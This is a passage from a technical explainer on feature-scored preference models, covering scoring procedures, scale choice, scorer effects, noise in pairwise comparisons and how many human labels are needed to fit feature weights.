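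Testing every version on the same comparisons makes small differences easier to detect. If two lists disagree on 100 of the 1,000 held-out comparisons, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1 percentage point. It would be about 2.1 points if each list had its own 1,000 comparisons and an accuracy of around 66%.

Suppose the original list is right on 55 of those 100, so the reworded list is 1 point less accurate. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −3 to +1 points. A developer who had decided in advance to accept a change of up to 2 points couldn't yet call the list stable, because the interval includes larger losses. With 4,000 comparisons and the same pattern of results, the interval would be about −2 to 0, which is just narrow enough.

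If the refitted weight on readability ranges from −0.1 to 0.2 across wordings, it doesn't support a conclusion about whether people like or dislike readable answers. The developer can also use the same scores to check for overlapping features, because they provide the correlations between different wordings of one feature that are needed to compute the heterotrait-monotrait ratio.

Choosing the most accurate of hundreds of combinations of wordings is unreliable, because some will do well on the held-out comparisons by luck. Averaging the scores from several wordings of a feature avoids that choice. If scores from different wordings of a feature correlate at 0.8, the average of three wordings correlates at about 0.92 with the average of another three. Averaging three wordings triples the number of requests, so it makes most sense for the few features whose scores change most with the wording.

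## How much do results change with the scoring procedure and the scoring model?

After fixing the feature descriptions, a developer still has to choose the scale, the number of features per request, the method for turning the scoring model's output into a number, and the scoring model. In the experiments so far, the last two choices can change accuracy by several points.

### Most likely score or weighted average

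Go and colleagues had the scoring model write its answer and took the number from the text. Thonet and colleagues instead used the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). They ended the scoring prompt with "Score:", so the next token should be a rating from 1 to 5, and then averaged the five ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the scorer gives a probability of 0.40 to a rating of 3 and 0.55 to a rating of 4, with the remaining 0.05 on tokens that aren't ratings. Dividing by 0.95 makes the two probabilities add up to 1:

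(0.40 × 3 + 0.55 × 4) / 0.95 = 3.58

Suppose a second response gets 0.10 for a 3 and 0.85 for a 4. Its weighted score is 3.89. The most likely rating is 4 for both responses, so a CPM would record a tie and the feature would have no effect on the comparison. With weighted scores, the second response is ahead by 0.32.

This method also needs only one pass through the model per feature, so it is faster than having the scorer write an explanation before the number. But it requires access to the token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. It also suits models that answer immediately. If a model reasons first, the reasoning may already determine the rating by the time the model writes the number, so almost all the probability could fall on one token.

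### Is the gain from the scores or from the fitting?

Thonet and colleagues compared their reward model with a CPM that used the same 20 features. The table shows how often each picked the response the simulated user had chosen, on test questions from the role-playing (DnD) and question-answering (ELIP) datasets. Random guessing would get 33.3% on DnD and 25% on ELIP. The scorers were two small open models, Meta's LLaMA-3.2-3B and Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini.

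| Preference model | DnD, LLaMA | DnD, Phi | ELIP, LLaMA | ELIP, Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPM | 58.5% | 66.5% | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| FaST's reward model | 63.9% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 75.3% |
| FaST's, with the most likely score | 58.4% | 67.0% | 62.0% | 72.9% |
| FaST's, with weights fitted to pairs | 63.2% | 68.1% | 69.9% | 75.2% |

FaST's model is more accurate in all four columns, but it also fits its weights differently. Each user picks one response out of K, and FaST models that choice directly:

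p(response r chosen) = exp(R_r) / (exp(R_1) + … + exp(R_K))

The CPM's logistic regression instead splits the choice into K − 1 separate comparisons, each between the chosen response and one of the others.

The last two rows of the table change one thing at a time. Going back to the most likely score lowers the accuracy of FaST's model by 2.4 to 9.0 points, which leaves it about as accurate as the CPM. Going back to pairwise fitting lowers it by 0.1 to 1.3 points. On the validation questions, using the most likely score lowers accuracy by 3.0 to 6.9 points, while the effect of pairwise fitting ranges from a 0.3-point gain to a 1.9-point loss. Most of FaST's advantage therefore comes from the weighted scores.

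The fitting method matters even less for ordinary preference data, which compares only two responses, because FaST's formula then reduces to the logistic regression that the CPM already uses. A developer with a CPM could therefore keep the combiner and change only how the CPM gets its scores. Comparing the first and last rows suggests that this would add 1.6 to 9.3 points on these datasets, though real users' preferences may be less regular than simulated ones.

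The weights still have to be fitted. Thonet and colleagues also tried using the average feature scores of a user's chosen responses as the weights, and accuracy fell to between 26% and 43%. Doubling the list to 40 features changed test accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.4 points, so on these datasets the method of setting the weights mattered more than the number of features.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also compared the most likely score with the average, but it rounded each average to a whole level, which removes the fractions that break ties. It therefore provides little evidence about how weighted scores affect comparisons. The paper tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text, on chatbot replies with three-level ratings. Replacing the most likely level with the rounded average changed agreement with human ratings from 56.2%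 to 55.4% for one way of asking the question, and from 64.6% to 66.7% for another.

How the question was asked made a larger difference. One method gave Jev the levels as a set of options, including "cannot assess". The other used the same descriptions as points on a scale, which Jev evaluates separately, according to its documentation. As normally used, the first method agreed with the human ratings 56.2% of the time and the second 66.7%. Since the levels were worded the same way in both, part of a feature's score can depend on how the scoring prompt presents its scale.

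### How many levels should the scale have?

Go and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10 and Thonet and colleagues used one from 1 to 5, but neither tested other scales. To estimate roughly what a shorter scale loses, suppose that response quality follows a normal distribution, the scorer measures it without error, and the levels are evenly spaced to preserve as much information as possible.

| Scale | Variance in quality that the scores capture | Pairs with tied scores |
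|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 64% | 50% |
| 1 to 5 | 92% | 24% |
| 1 to 10 | 97% | 14% |

Moving from yes-or-no scores to five levels helps much more than moving from five levels to ten. Real comparisons will produce more ties than comparisons of random responses, because two responses to the same prompt are usually more alike.

Real scorers also underuse parts of the scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested three inexpensive current models as judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Human raters put 36.3% of their ratings of learners' essays in the top two of five levels, while no judge put more than 4.2% there. On the three-level scale for chatbot replies, Gemini and DeepSeek mostly used the top and bottom levels, putting only 13.5% and 10.3% of their ratings in the middle, compared with 32.6% of the human labels.

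A developer should count how often the scorer uses each level before adding more levels. If nearly every response gets a 7 or an 8, a 10-point scale is in practice a two-point scale. Weighted scores reduce the problem because they can fall between levels. Even a yes-or-no question can give a fine-grained score if the developer uses the probability of "yes" as the score.

### One feature per request or all together?

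Scoring all the features in one request is cheaper than scoring each one separately, but one rating can then influence another. The same comparison of judges tested the three language models both ways on about 5,000 ratings from nine sets of texts, with about five criteria per text.

| | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings that differ between separate and joint requests | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
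| Ratings that differ when an identical joint request is repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Change in accuracy from joint requests, all texts | +1.5 points | +1.4 points | +0.3 points |
| The same, without the learners' essays | −0.5 points | −0.7 points | +1.2 points |

More than half of the apparent effect of joint scoring is ordinary variation between runs. On the texts used for the repeat test, the share of ratings that changed was 9.5, 3.5 and 10.3 percentage points higher when switching between separate and joint requests than when repeating a request. The separate and joint runs were eight days apart, so an update to one of the models could have contributed to these differences.

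Joint requests didn't clearly make the judges more or less accurate. The small gains for Luna and Gemini came from the essays, and when the essays are excluded, all three changes are within sampling error. Gemini lost 4.5 points on HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies that resembles preference-model data, but this loss was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

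Joint scoring needed only about a fifth as many requests as separate scoring, but it cut the cost by only about 45% for Luna and Gemini and 18% for DeepSeek. This is probably because much of the cost comes from the reasoning that the judge writes about each criterion, which both procedures require. For a feature-scored preference model, separate requests seem worth the extra cost if the developer wants to interpret the weights, because joint scoring can strengthen the halo effect.

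### Does the order of the features matter?

Order can matter only when features share a request and earlier scores pull later ones towards them.

A combiner can partly correct for the influence of earlier scores on later ones if the features are always scored in the same order. Suppose people care equally about factuality and detail, each with a true weight of 0.2. The scorer rates factuality first, and the detail score it then gives is 70% detail and 30% factuality. The regression can make the same predictions as it would with a pure detail score by giving factuality a weight of 0.11 and detail a weight of 0.29. But anyone reading those weights would think that detail matters more than twice as much as factuality.

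Shuffling the features for each response would make this worse for prediction, because the mixture would keep changing and no single set of weights could undo it. It is better to fix the order, then rescore a sample with the order reversed. If the refitted weights change a lot, scoring each feature in a separate request is safer.

### How much does the scorer matter?

In Thonet and colleagues' results, the choice of scorer affects accuracy about as much as the choice of method, and often more. On DnD, replacing LLaMA with Phi raised accuracy by 8.0 points for the CPM and 5.5 for FaST's model. Replacing the CPM with FaST's model raised it by 5.4 points with LLaMA and 2.9 with Phi. On both datasets, the older CPM with the better scorer beat FaST's model with the worse one, by 66.5% to 63.9% on DnD and 72.8% to 71.0% on ELIP.

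Changing the method can affect results more than changing the scorer. On ELIP, changing the method added 10.4 points with LLaMA, while changing the scorer added 4.3 points for FaST's model. LLaMA benefited more than Phi from weighted scores on both datasets, perhaps because its most likely rating was the same for many responses. Comparing preference models that use different scorers can therefore easily make a gain from the scorer look like a gain from the method.

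Go and colleagues tested the effect of scorer size using Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, with the training set fixed at 10,000 comparisons. As the scorer grew, the CPM's best-of-16 win rate rose steadily, and its scores came closer to those of a reference model trained on much more data. They expected the trend to continue with larger scorers, and GPT-3.5's higher win rates fit that expectation. All of these models are far behind current ones, so the test is mainly of historical interest. It shows that very small scorers limited performance in 2023, but it doesn't show where the gains from larger scorers level off.

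More recent results suggest that a more expensive scorer may add little. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* repeated its tests with higher-priced models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. OpenAI's cost about eight times as much to run as Luna, and Google's about three times as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Jev, which cost less than any of the language models, was significantly less accurate than the cheaper ones in 4 of 27 comparisons and significantly more accurate in 4. Against the more expensive ones, it was significantly less accurate in 4 of 27 and significantly more accurate in 2. These tests don't isolate the effect of capability, because Google's and DeepSeek's higher-priced models were older than their cheaper ones.

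Different scorers also tend to make the same mistakes. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the three cheaper language models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Human raters disagreed on many of these cases, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. Averaging scores from several models can't remove a mistake that they all make. Taking the median rating of several judges never significantly beat the most accurate single judge.

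### When a judge does worse than a constant guess

Some of the judges were less accurate than a guess made without reading the response. The table shows how often each judge matched the human label on two of the datasets. On HelpSteer2, the guess is always the same level. On LFQA, which contains long answers to questions from Reddit, it depends only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer. The Decider is Perplexity's counterpart to Jev.

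| | HelpSteer2 | LFQA |
|---|---|---|
| Guess without reading the response | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.2% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.6% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46.8% | 65.0% |
| Jev, most likely level | 48.6% | 68.7% |
| Decider, most likely level | 63.1% | 69.5% |

On HelpSteer2, only the Decider beats the constant guess, and the difference is not significant. The Decider's training data included ratings from HelpSteer2, so its lead over the other judges may not hold on new data. On LFQA, no judge differs significantly from the constant guess.

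These results understate how useful the judges would be in a preference model. A constant guess is useless to a combiner because it always gives both responses the same score. A judge that is uniformly too strict loses accuracy in this table but does no harm in comparisons, because it lowers both scores equally. Much of the judges' apparent failure on the learners' essays came from strictness, since the language models' ratings averaged about 0.8 to 1.3 levels below the human ones.

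HelpSteer2 is more worrying because the judges ranked its responses poorly too. When the researchers combined each judge's ratings into one score per response, the rank correlation with the human helpfulness score was between 0.12 and 0.27 for Jev and the three language models, compared with 0.44 to 0.92 on the other datasets with graded ratings. The labels may be part of the problem. HelpSteer2's human ratings for correctness have a correlation of 0.94 with those for helpfulness, so the raters may have been recording an overall impression for both. A scorer that judged correctness strictly would then disagree with them.

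Before fitting a preference model, a developer could have people rate a few hundred responses on each feature and compare their ratings with the scorer's by rank correlation rather than exact agreement.

### What a combiner recovers from distorted scores

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* simulates changes in scoring prompts by distorting judges' scores, and also measures how much of the resulting error a fitted combiner corrects. Ten judges each rated one property, such as truthfulness or conciseness, for 2,000 prompts and answers. A language model playing 14 personas, including a child, a professor and a CEO, supplied the preference scores to predict. The paper evaluated each combiner by its R² on those scores.

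| Combiner | R² with undistorted scores |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Plain average of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Best linear regression baseline | 0.544 |
| A fitted curve for each judge, added up | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

When the researchers distorted the judges' scores, the plain average lost up to 40% of its R². The fitted combiners were fairly stable, and the version that fits a curve for each judge was the most stable. A fitted curve can stretch a part of the scale that a judge has compressed, while a linear model can only rescale the whole range.

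This is encouraging for feature-scored preference models, but the experiment exaggerates the advantage of fitting. R² penalises uniform shifts in the scores, but these shifts don't affect comparisons, even with a plain average, unless scores hit the end of the scale. Fitting should therefore improve comparisons mostly by weighting the judges and correcting uneven distortions. The preference scores were also simulated, so the results don't show how well the combiners would predict human choices.

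### Why noise hurts comparisons more than single scores

Random errors in scores are a bigger problem when comparing two responses than when rating one. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between responses rather than noise. Suppose a feature's scores have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.8, so the noise variance is 0.2, and the scores of two responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, because an easy question tends to get two good answers.

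The difference between the two scores has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The noise in the two scores is independent, so it adds up to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Only 0.6 of the variance in the difference is real. In general,

reliability of the difference = (reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

Subtracting one response's score from the other's cancels what the two responses have in common but keeps the noise from both. The more alike the responses are, the more of the score difference is noise. The last column assumes that the real differences and the noise are normally distributed.

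| Correlation between the two responses' scores | Reliability of the difference | Pairs ranked in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 22% |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 30% |

A scorer that looks reliable on a mixed set of prompts can be much less reliable at choosing between two answers to the same prompt. Best-of-n sampling is a hard case because all the responses come from the same model and answer the same prompt. A developer should measure the reliability of score differences by scoring both responses in a sample of comparisons twice and correlating the two sets of differences.

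Averaging repeated scores reduces random noise. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, scoring each response twice halves the noise variance to 0.1 per response. The difference between two responses' scores then has a variance of 0.8, of which 0.6 is real, so its reliability rises to 0.75 and the share of pairs in the wrong order falls from 22% to 17%. Repeating a request doesn't reduce errors that the scorer makes every time. Averaging over different wordings or scorers is more promising for those errors, as long as they don't all lead to the same error.

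## How few labelled comparisons are enough to fit the weights?

Getting a second rating from the scorer takes only one more request, but a person has to label each comparison. Go and colleagues' CPM has only 14 weights to fit, so it should need far fewer comparisons than a standard preference model with billions of parameters. A few hundred may be enough to predict choices nearly as well as the feature list allows, but interpreting individual weights takes thousands.

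### The √(d/n) rule

The usual estimate is that fitting d weights to n comparisons leaves an error of order √(d/n). For 14 weights, √(d/n) is 0.17 with 500 comparisons and 0.04 with 10,000. This leaves out a constant factor, which is about 2 for a model like the CPM.

To see where the rule comes from, take one feature whose score differences have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to those of the other features. If a person prefers the first response with probability p, their choice carries p(1 − p) units of information about the weight, which is about 0.25 when p is near 0.5. After n comparisons, the standard error of the weight is

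1 / √(0.25n) = 2 / √n

or 0.09 for 500 comparisons. The squared errors of d such weights add up to 4d/n, so the total error is 2√(d/n), or 0.33 for 14 weights and 500 comparisons.

An error of 0.09 is large compared with the weights. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, only four of the CPM's 14 weights are above 0.18, twice that error, so 500 comparisons would hardly be enough to distinguish the other ten from zero. Estimating one weight to within 0.05 takes about 6,400 comparisons, or about 34,000 if the feature overlaps with others enough to have a variance inflation factor of 5.3.

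The rule assumes that people's choices follow a logistic formula in the listed scores, that the comparisons are independent, and that n is much larger than d. It also assumes that the developer fixed the list without looking at these comparisons.

The nearest formal result is for a slightly different task. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) bounds the number of questions, n, that a system must ask a user to find a response whose true score is within ε of the best in a pool. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the bound grows roughly as d/ε², so ε shrinks like √(d/n). But the system chooses each question to be informative, and all the questions concern one prompt, whereas a developer fitting a CPM usually has a fixed sample of comparisons across thousands of prompts.

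The practical version of the method needs far fewer questions because it rules out any weights that contradict one of the user's answers. This works if the user never makes a mistake, but one careless answer could rule out the true weights.

### From errors in the weights to accuracy

Errors in the weights matter for prediction only when they change which response gets the higher score. Suppose the best possible weights for a list predict 70% of choices, the score differences are normally distributed, and the fit uses no penalty. The accuracy on new comparisons is then roughly:

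| Comparisons | √(d/n), 14 weights | Accuracy, 14 weights | Pairs that two separate fits rank in opposite orders | Accuracy, 50 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 66% | 26% | no reliable fit |
| 500 | 0.17 | 69% | 13% | 67% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 70% | 7% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 70% | 3% | 70% |

With 14 weights, 500 comparisons bring accuracy within about a percentage point of its limit. Overlap between features makes the individual weights less certain but doesn't change accuracy in this calculation.

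With 50 weights and only 100 comparisons, some set of weights will often predict every training choice. Scaling up those weights then always improves the fit, so it has no finite solution. Adding a penalty on large weights solves this problem and should also make the other small fits slightly more accurate.

### The floor that more labels cannot lower

More comparisons can only bring the fitted weights closer to the best weights for the list. If the list omits something people care about, or the scorer rates a feature badly, some error remains however many comparisons the developer collects.

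Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, separate the two parts in a bound for preference models in general:

error of the fitted model ≤ error of the best model of that kind + a term that shrinks with more data

For a feature list, "the best model of that kind" means the list with perfect weights. In the table, a list with a limit of 70% reaches 66% with only 100 comparisons, which is as high as a list with a limit of 66% could get even with a million. So once a developer has a few hundred comparisons, improving the list or the scorer may help more than collecting more labels.

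A small group of raters creates another limit. Suppose a model's accuracy averages 70% but varies between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points. For a developer measuring that average, the standard error depends on how many people supply the comparisons:

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 points |
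| 10 | unlimited | 3.2 points |

The first three rows all use 1,000 comparisons. Unlimited comparisons from ten people are less informative than ten from each of 100 people, because ten people's choices don't show how other raters differ. Barreto and colleagues prove a general bound with the same pattern, and conclude that for a fixed number of labels, it is best to get each one from a different rater. Fitting has the same problem, since weights fitted to ten people's choices will reflect their tastes.

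### The CPM data-size test

Go and colleagues tested how much data a CPM needs by checking whether two separately fitted models agree. They fitted models A and B to two samples from HH-RLHF that had no comparisons in common. They then took the response that A scored highest out of n and measured the difference between A's and B's scores for it. They repeated this with sample sizes from 100 to 10,000, for CPMs with each of the two scorers and for the standard preference model.

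This test is demanding because the response is selected by A's score. The response that A scores highest is often one that it overrates because of chance patterns in its sample. B was fitted to a different sample, so it is unlikely to make the same error. The gap between the two scores therefore shows how much the selection depends on A's sample.

The two CPMs quickly came to agree more as the samples grew, and Go and colleagues describe their agreement as stable above 500 comparisons. The standard models agreed poorly, especially when the samples were small. This pattern fits the √(d/n) rule, although in the idealized table, two 14-weight fits to 500 comparisons still rank 13% of pairs in opposite orders.

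But two fits can agree and both be inaccurate. A model that gave every response a score of 5 would agree perfectly with a copy fitted to any other sample, and it would be useless. The two CPMs share a feature list and a scorer, so a missing feature or a consistent scoring error affects both and can't be detected by comparing them.

The test therefore shows that about 500 comparisons make the CPM's scores fairly repeatable. To show that 500 are enough for good predictions, Go and colleagues would also have needed to measure each model's accuracy on the same held-out human choices.

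### FaST with fewer than 100 questions

Thonet and colleagues measured how well models fitted on small training sets predict held-out choices. Their method, FaST, fits a separate set of 20 weights for each simulated user. The role-playing dataset, DnD, has ten characters as users and 1,290 choices in all. The question-answering dataset, ELIP, has eight users and 800 choices.

GPT-4o generated 200 situations for DnD, and the researchers removed near-duplicates until 129 were left, so that the test situations wouldn't repeat the training ones. They picked the ELIP questions by hand from an existing collection of open-ended questions. They used half of each questionnaire (64 DnD situations and 50 ELIP questions) for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing.

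The table compares FaST's reward model with a standard preference model made by fine-tuning the same language model. It also includes a method that puts the user's training choices in a prompt and asks the language model to predict the next choice. Random guessing would score 33.3% on DnD and 25% on ELIP.

| Preference model | DnD, training | DnD, test | ELIP, training | ELIP, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
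| FaST's, with Phi | 75.3% | 69.4% | 80.6% | 75.3% |
| Standard, with Phi | 96.0% | 63.9% | 99.6% | 72.0% |
| FaST's, with LLaMA | 71.7% | 63.9% | 75.9% | 71.0% |
| Standard, with LLaMA | 97.9% | 62.6% | 99.8% | 70.9% |
| Past choices in a prompt, with Phi | 83.3% | 45.5% | 50.3% | 30.0% |

The standard models predict almost all of the training choices but far fewer of the test choices, as expected for models with billions of parameters trained on about 60 examples. FaST's models have much smaller gaps between training and test accuracy. With more training questions, FaST's test accuracy would tend to rise and its training accuracy to fall until they met, so the limit for this list and scorer on DnD is probably somewhere between 69% and 75%.

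FaST's model leads by 5.5 points on DnD and 3.3 on ELIP with Phi, but by only 1.3 and 0.1 points with LLaMA. So even with 50 or 64 training questions, the standard model can be almost as good if FaST's scorer is poor. Sampling error makes the smaller differences uncertain. If all the simulated choices were independent, each test accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.6 points on DnD and 1.9 on ELIP.

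Thonet and colleagues also trained on only 32, 16 and 8 contexts (situations or questions). FaST's model was more accurate than the standard one at every size. On ELIP, it kept its accuracy with as few as 16 questions, fewer than the number of weights. However, they compared the versions that did best on the validation questions, which used Phi for FaST and LLaMA for the standard model. The comparison therefore can't show whether FaST would also lead at small sizes if both used LLaMA.

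The advantage in prediction only partly carried over to training a language model for each user. On the test questions, a judge preferred the answers from FaST to those from the standard preference model 60.0% of the time on DnD but only 48.3% on ELIP. In both cases, the researchers sampled answers, scored them and fine-tuned on the best ones.

### Why simulated users may need fewer labels

Sixteen questions with four answers each give 48 pairwise comparisons, and √(20/48) is 0.65, which would normally mean a poor fit. Several things about ELIP probably make the task easier than the rule suggests.

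The eight users cover every combination of three either-or preferences: child-friendly or expert, concise or detailed, and humorous or impersonal. The fit has 20 weights, but it mostly has to determine which side of each of these three scales a user is on. If only three directions matter, the relevant figure is √(3/48), or 0.25.

GPT-4o also made each user's choices from a written profile, so those choices are probably more consistent than a real person's. People get tired, misread answers and change their minds, and each mistaken label moves the weights in the wrong direction.

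ELIP is also easier because GPT-4o had a part in both writing the answers and proposing the features. This probably raises the limit on accuracy, but it might not change how many labelled comparisons the fit needs to reach that limit.

DnD is a somewhat harder test because its characters have backgrounds, moral outlooks and personalities instead of three settings, and the available actions don't always suit them. The actions chosen for Grog, the impulsive barbarian, scored only 2.87 out of 5 for how well they matched his profile, against an average of 3.46 across all characters. A language model trained with FaST on those choices scored 3.30 for Grog. The weights apparently captured a tendency in his choices even though the best available action was often a poor fit.

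Thonet and colleagues acknowledge that simple profiles may miss the variety of real preferences, and they suggest a study in which people make the choices. A developer could run a small version by asking 20 people to answer the same 100 questions, then repeat 20 of them a week later. The developer could use the repeated answers to measure how inconsistent people are, and the rest to measure how quickly accuracy rises with more labels.

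### Learned features shared across users

Barreto and colleagues learn features from the comparisons of many users, whereas FaST gets its named features from a language model. They replace the final layer of Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google, with one that outputs a set of features for each response, for example 32 numbers. Each training user has their own weights on these features, and training adjusts the language model and all the users' weights together. For a new user, they keep the features fixed and fit only the weights with a logistic regression, much as in a CPM.

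The model was trained on 60,829 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, but simulated users chose between them. A program computed 13 properties of each response, such as its length and number of adverbs. Each simulated user liked or disliked each property, so there were 8,192 possible users. The model had to learn useful features from the users' choices without seeing the 13 properties.

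With ten comparisons from each of 500 new simulated users, the model predicted about 70% of their choices on test questions. Thirty comparisons were enough for it to adapt well, and more brought only small gains. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten comparisons in a prompt, did no better than chance. Both are old models, so a current one might do better. The simulated users also never contradicted themselves.

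In the same experiment, Barreto and colleagues also trained an ordinary preference model without identifying which user made each choice, then fitted a new user's weights on its internal features. This did no better than not adjusting for the user. Fitting a few weights therefore works only if the features already distinguish the things users disagree about. A feature list written for the average user could have the same problem, since GPT-4o or a human author might leave out properties that some people like and others dislike.

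The experiment with more realistic preferences used existing reward models in place of users, because people's choices had shaped those models. One model at a time served as the new user and supplied 50 comparisons. The learned features matched or beat both alternatives in most cases, but the researchers had kept only examples on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority.

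Each user needs to supply only ten comparisons, but learning the features took more than 60,000, so the total per user is small only if a developer reuses those features for many users. The learned features also have no names, so a developer can't check what they measure or deliberately remove one. A feature list doesn't need those 60,000 comparisons because the scorer can already interpret a word like "humorous" roughly correctly.

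### Does accuracy level off after 80 labels?

*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an even smaller number of human labels for a fixed list. For each task, the system has a language model generate 17 measures of quality, adds others from a bank of 48 existing measures, and narrows the pool to 30. It then ranks the 30 using a regression on human feedback, keeps the top five and refits their weights.

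The labels are ratings or yes-or-no judgments of single responses, not comparisons. The researchers varied the number of labels from 5 to as many as 640 on three tasks (simplifying sentences, chatbot answers and code completion). On all three, agreement with human judgments stopped improving after about 80 labels.

The method of fitting helps to explain why so few are enough. It standardises all the scores and gives each measure a weight in proportion to its covariance with the human ratings:

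w = Xᵀy / |Xᵀy|

where X contains the scores and y the ratings. Logistic regression tries to work out what each feature adds to the others, which takes many labels when features overlap. This method looks at each measure separately, so its weights are much more stable. The cost is that it counts overlapping measures more than once. With 80 labels, this seems a reasonable exchange. With 10,000, a developer would probably do better with a regression that accounts for overlap.

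An early plateau can also mean that the listed measures predict preferences poorly even with the best weights. Ryan and colleagues measured agreement using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. With Qwen3-32B as the scorer, τ was 0.342 for chatbot answers and 0.145 for code completion. Ignoring ties, these correspond to ranking 67% and 57% of pairs correctly. Once the weights are close to optimal, improving on 57% requires better measures rather than more labels.

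For chatbot answers, asking the same model for one overall rating gave a τ of 0.334, so generating, choosing and weighting the measures added almost nothing. The gain was larger on product descriptions, where τ rose from 0.272 to 0.382. The method can also fail with very little data. For travel plans, with 37 training examples and GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, τ was −0.034, no better than chance.

The results also support keeping the candidate pool small when labels are scarce. With 10 or 20 labels on code completion, the generated measures alone beat the full pool. With more than 80 labels, the full pool did slightly better on all three tasks. Ryan and colleagues suggest that weak measures match a small sample by chance, and their software leaves out the existing measures by default when a user has fewer than 80 labels.

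### Costs that the label count leaves out

The labelled data for a feature-scored model includes both the comparisons used to fit the weights and any labels used to design the feature list, such as the 70 comparisons behind Auto-Rubric's criteria.

Testing the model can take more labels than fitting it. Estimating an accuracy of about 70% to within 3 points either way takes around 900 held-out comparisons. A developer who fits on 500 comparisons and tests on 100 could estimate accuracy only to within about 9 points either way, which is too imprecise to tell a good feature list from a mediocre one.

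The language model that scores the features has also learned from an enormous amount of text and usually from human feedback, which may include comparisons much like the ones the developer is trying to predict. A standard preference model starts from a pretrained model too, but its new output layer has to learn from the comparisons which responses deserve high scores. So the CPM needs few new labels partly because its scorer has already learned from earlier ones.

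Scoring requests are the remaining cost. Go and colleagues sampled 20,000 comparisons from each dataset. With 13 features and two responses per comparison, scoring one dataset takes

13 × 2 × 20,000 = 520,000 requests

and scoring both takes more than a million.

| Task | Scoring requests |
|---|---|
| Fit on 500 comparisons | 13,000 |
| Fit on 20,000 comparisons | 520,000 |
| Pick the best of 16 responses to one prompt | 208 |
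| Do the same for 10,000 prompts | 2,080,000 |

A smaller training set saves requests as well as labels, but using the model can soon take more requests than fitting it. Best-of-16 selection for one prompt takes 208 requests with the language-model-scored model. A standard preference model takes 16 passes through the network, one per response.

FaST's fitting time also leaves out some of the computation. Fitting the weights for all eight ELIP users took about 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with about 50 minutes on a high-end graphics processor to fine-tune the standard models. But the 7 seconds don't include scoring the answers. Scoring four answers to each of 100 questions on 20 features takes 8,000 passes through the scorer. The scores don't depend on the user, so they can be reused for any number of users.

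A developer who changes the scoring model can reuse the human labels but has to score the responses again and refit the weights. Ryan and colleagues found that measures designed with one language model performed worse when another applied them, and they recommend repeating the process when a better model appears.

### When does a standard preference model overtake?

A standard preference model learns slowly, but it isn't limited to a fixed list of features. With enough comparisons, it should outperform a feature-scored model whose list is incomplete. Published results differ on how many comparisons this takes.

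In best-of-16 selection on HH-RLHF, the CPM with Flan-T5 did far better than a standard model trained on the same comparisons, but worse than the reference model, which was trained on a much larger collection. This suggests that a standard model would overtake the CPM somewhere between those two amounts of data. However, the reference model also used a different base model and other datasets, so its lead isn't due to the number of comparisons alone.

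Sharma and colleagues' results suggest an earlier crossing point. Their 52-billion-parameter standard model was about as accurate as their feature-based one, which they fitted to roughly 14,000 comparisons from the same dataset. With LLaMA on ELIP, the standard model matched FaST's after 50 questions. The crossing point therefore depends heavily on the base model, the scorer and how easy the preferences are to learn.

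The number of comparisons a standard model needs to overtake a feature list is also very sensitive to small changes in either model's limit. Suppose the list has already reached its limit of 70%. The standard model's limit is 74%, but it falls 10 points short of that with 1,000 comparisons, and the shortfall halves each time the data quadruples. The standard model then gets 64% with 1,000 comparisons and 69% with 4,000, and it overtakes the list at about 6,000. If its limit were 72%, it would overtake at 25,000. Raising the list's limit to 72% instead, for example by adding a missing feature, would have the same effect.

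The way to find the crossing point is to plot a learning curve, which shows accuracy on the same held-out comparisons for training sets of increasing size. Go and colleagues plotted agreement between fits instead, and Thonet and colleagues' curve stops at 64 situations. A developer could produce a more informative one as follows:

1. Set aside 4,000 comparisons for testing and choose the feature list without looking at them.
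2. Draw training sets of 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 comparisons, with several random draws of each of the smaller sizes.
3. Fit the combiner and fine-tune the standard model on the same sets, using the same language model as the scorer and as the starting point for fine-tuning.
4. Choose the penalty and training settings again at each size, using only the training set.
5. Add two models that need no labels: the helpfulness score alone, and an unweighted average of all the features.

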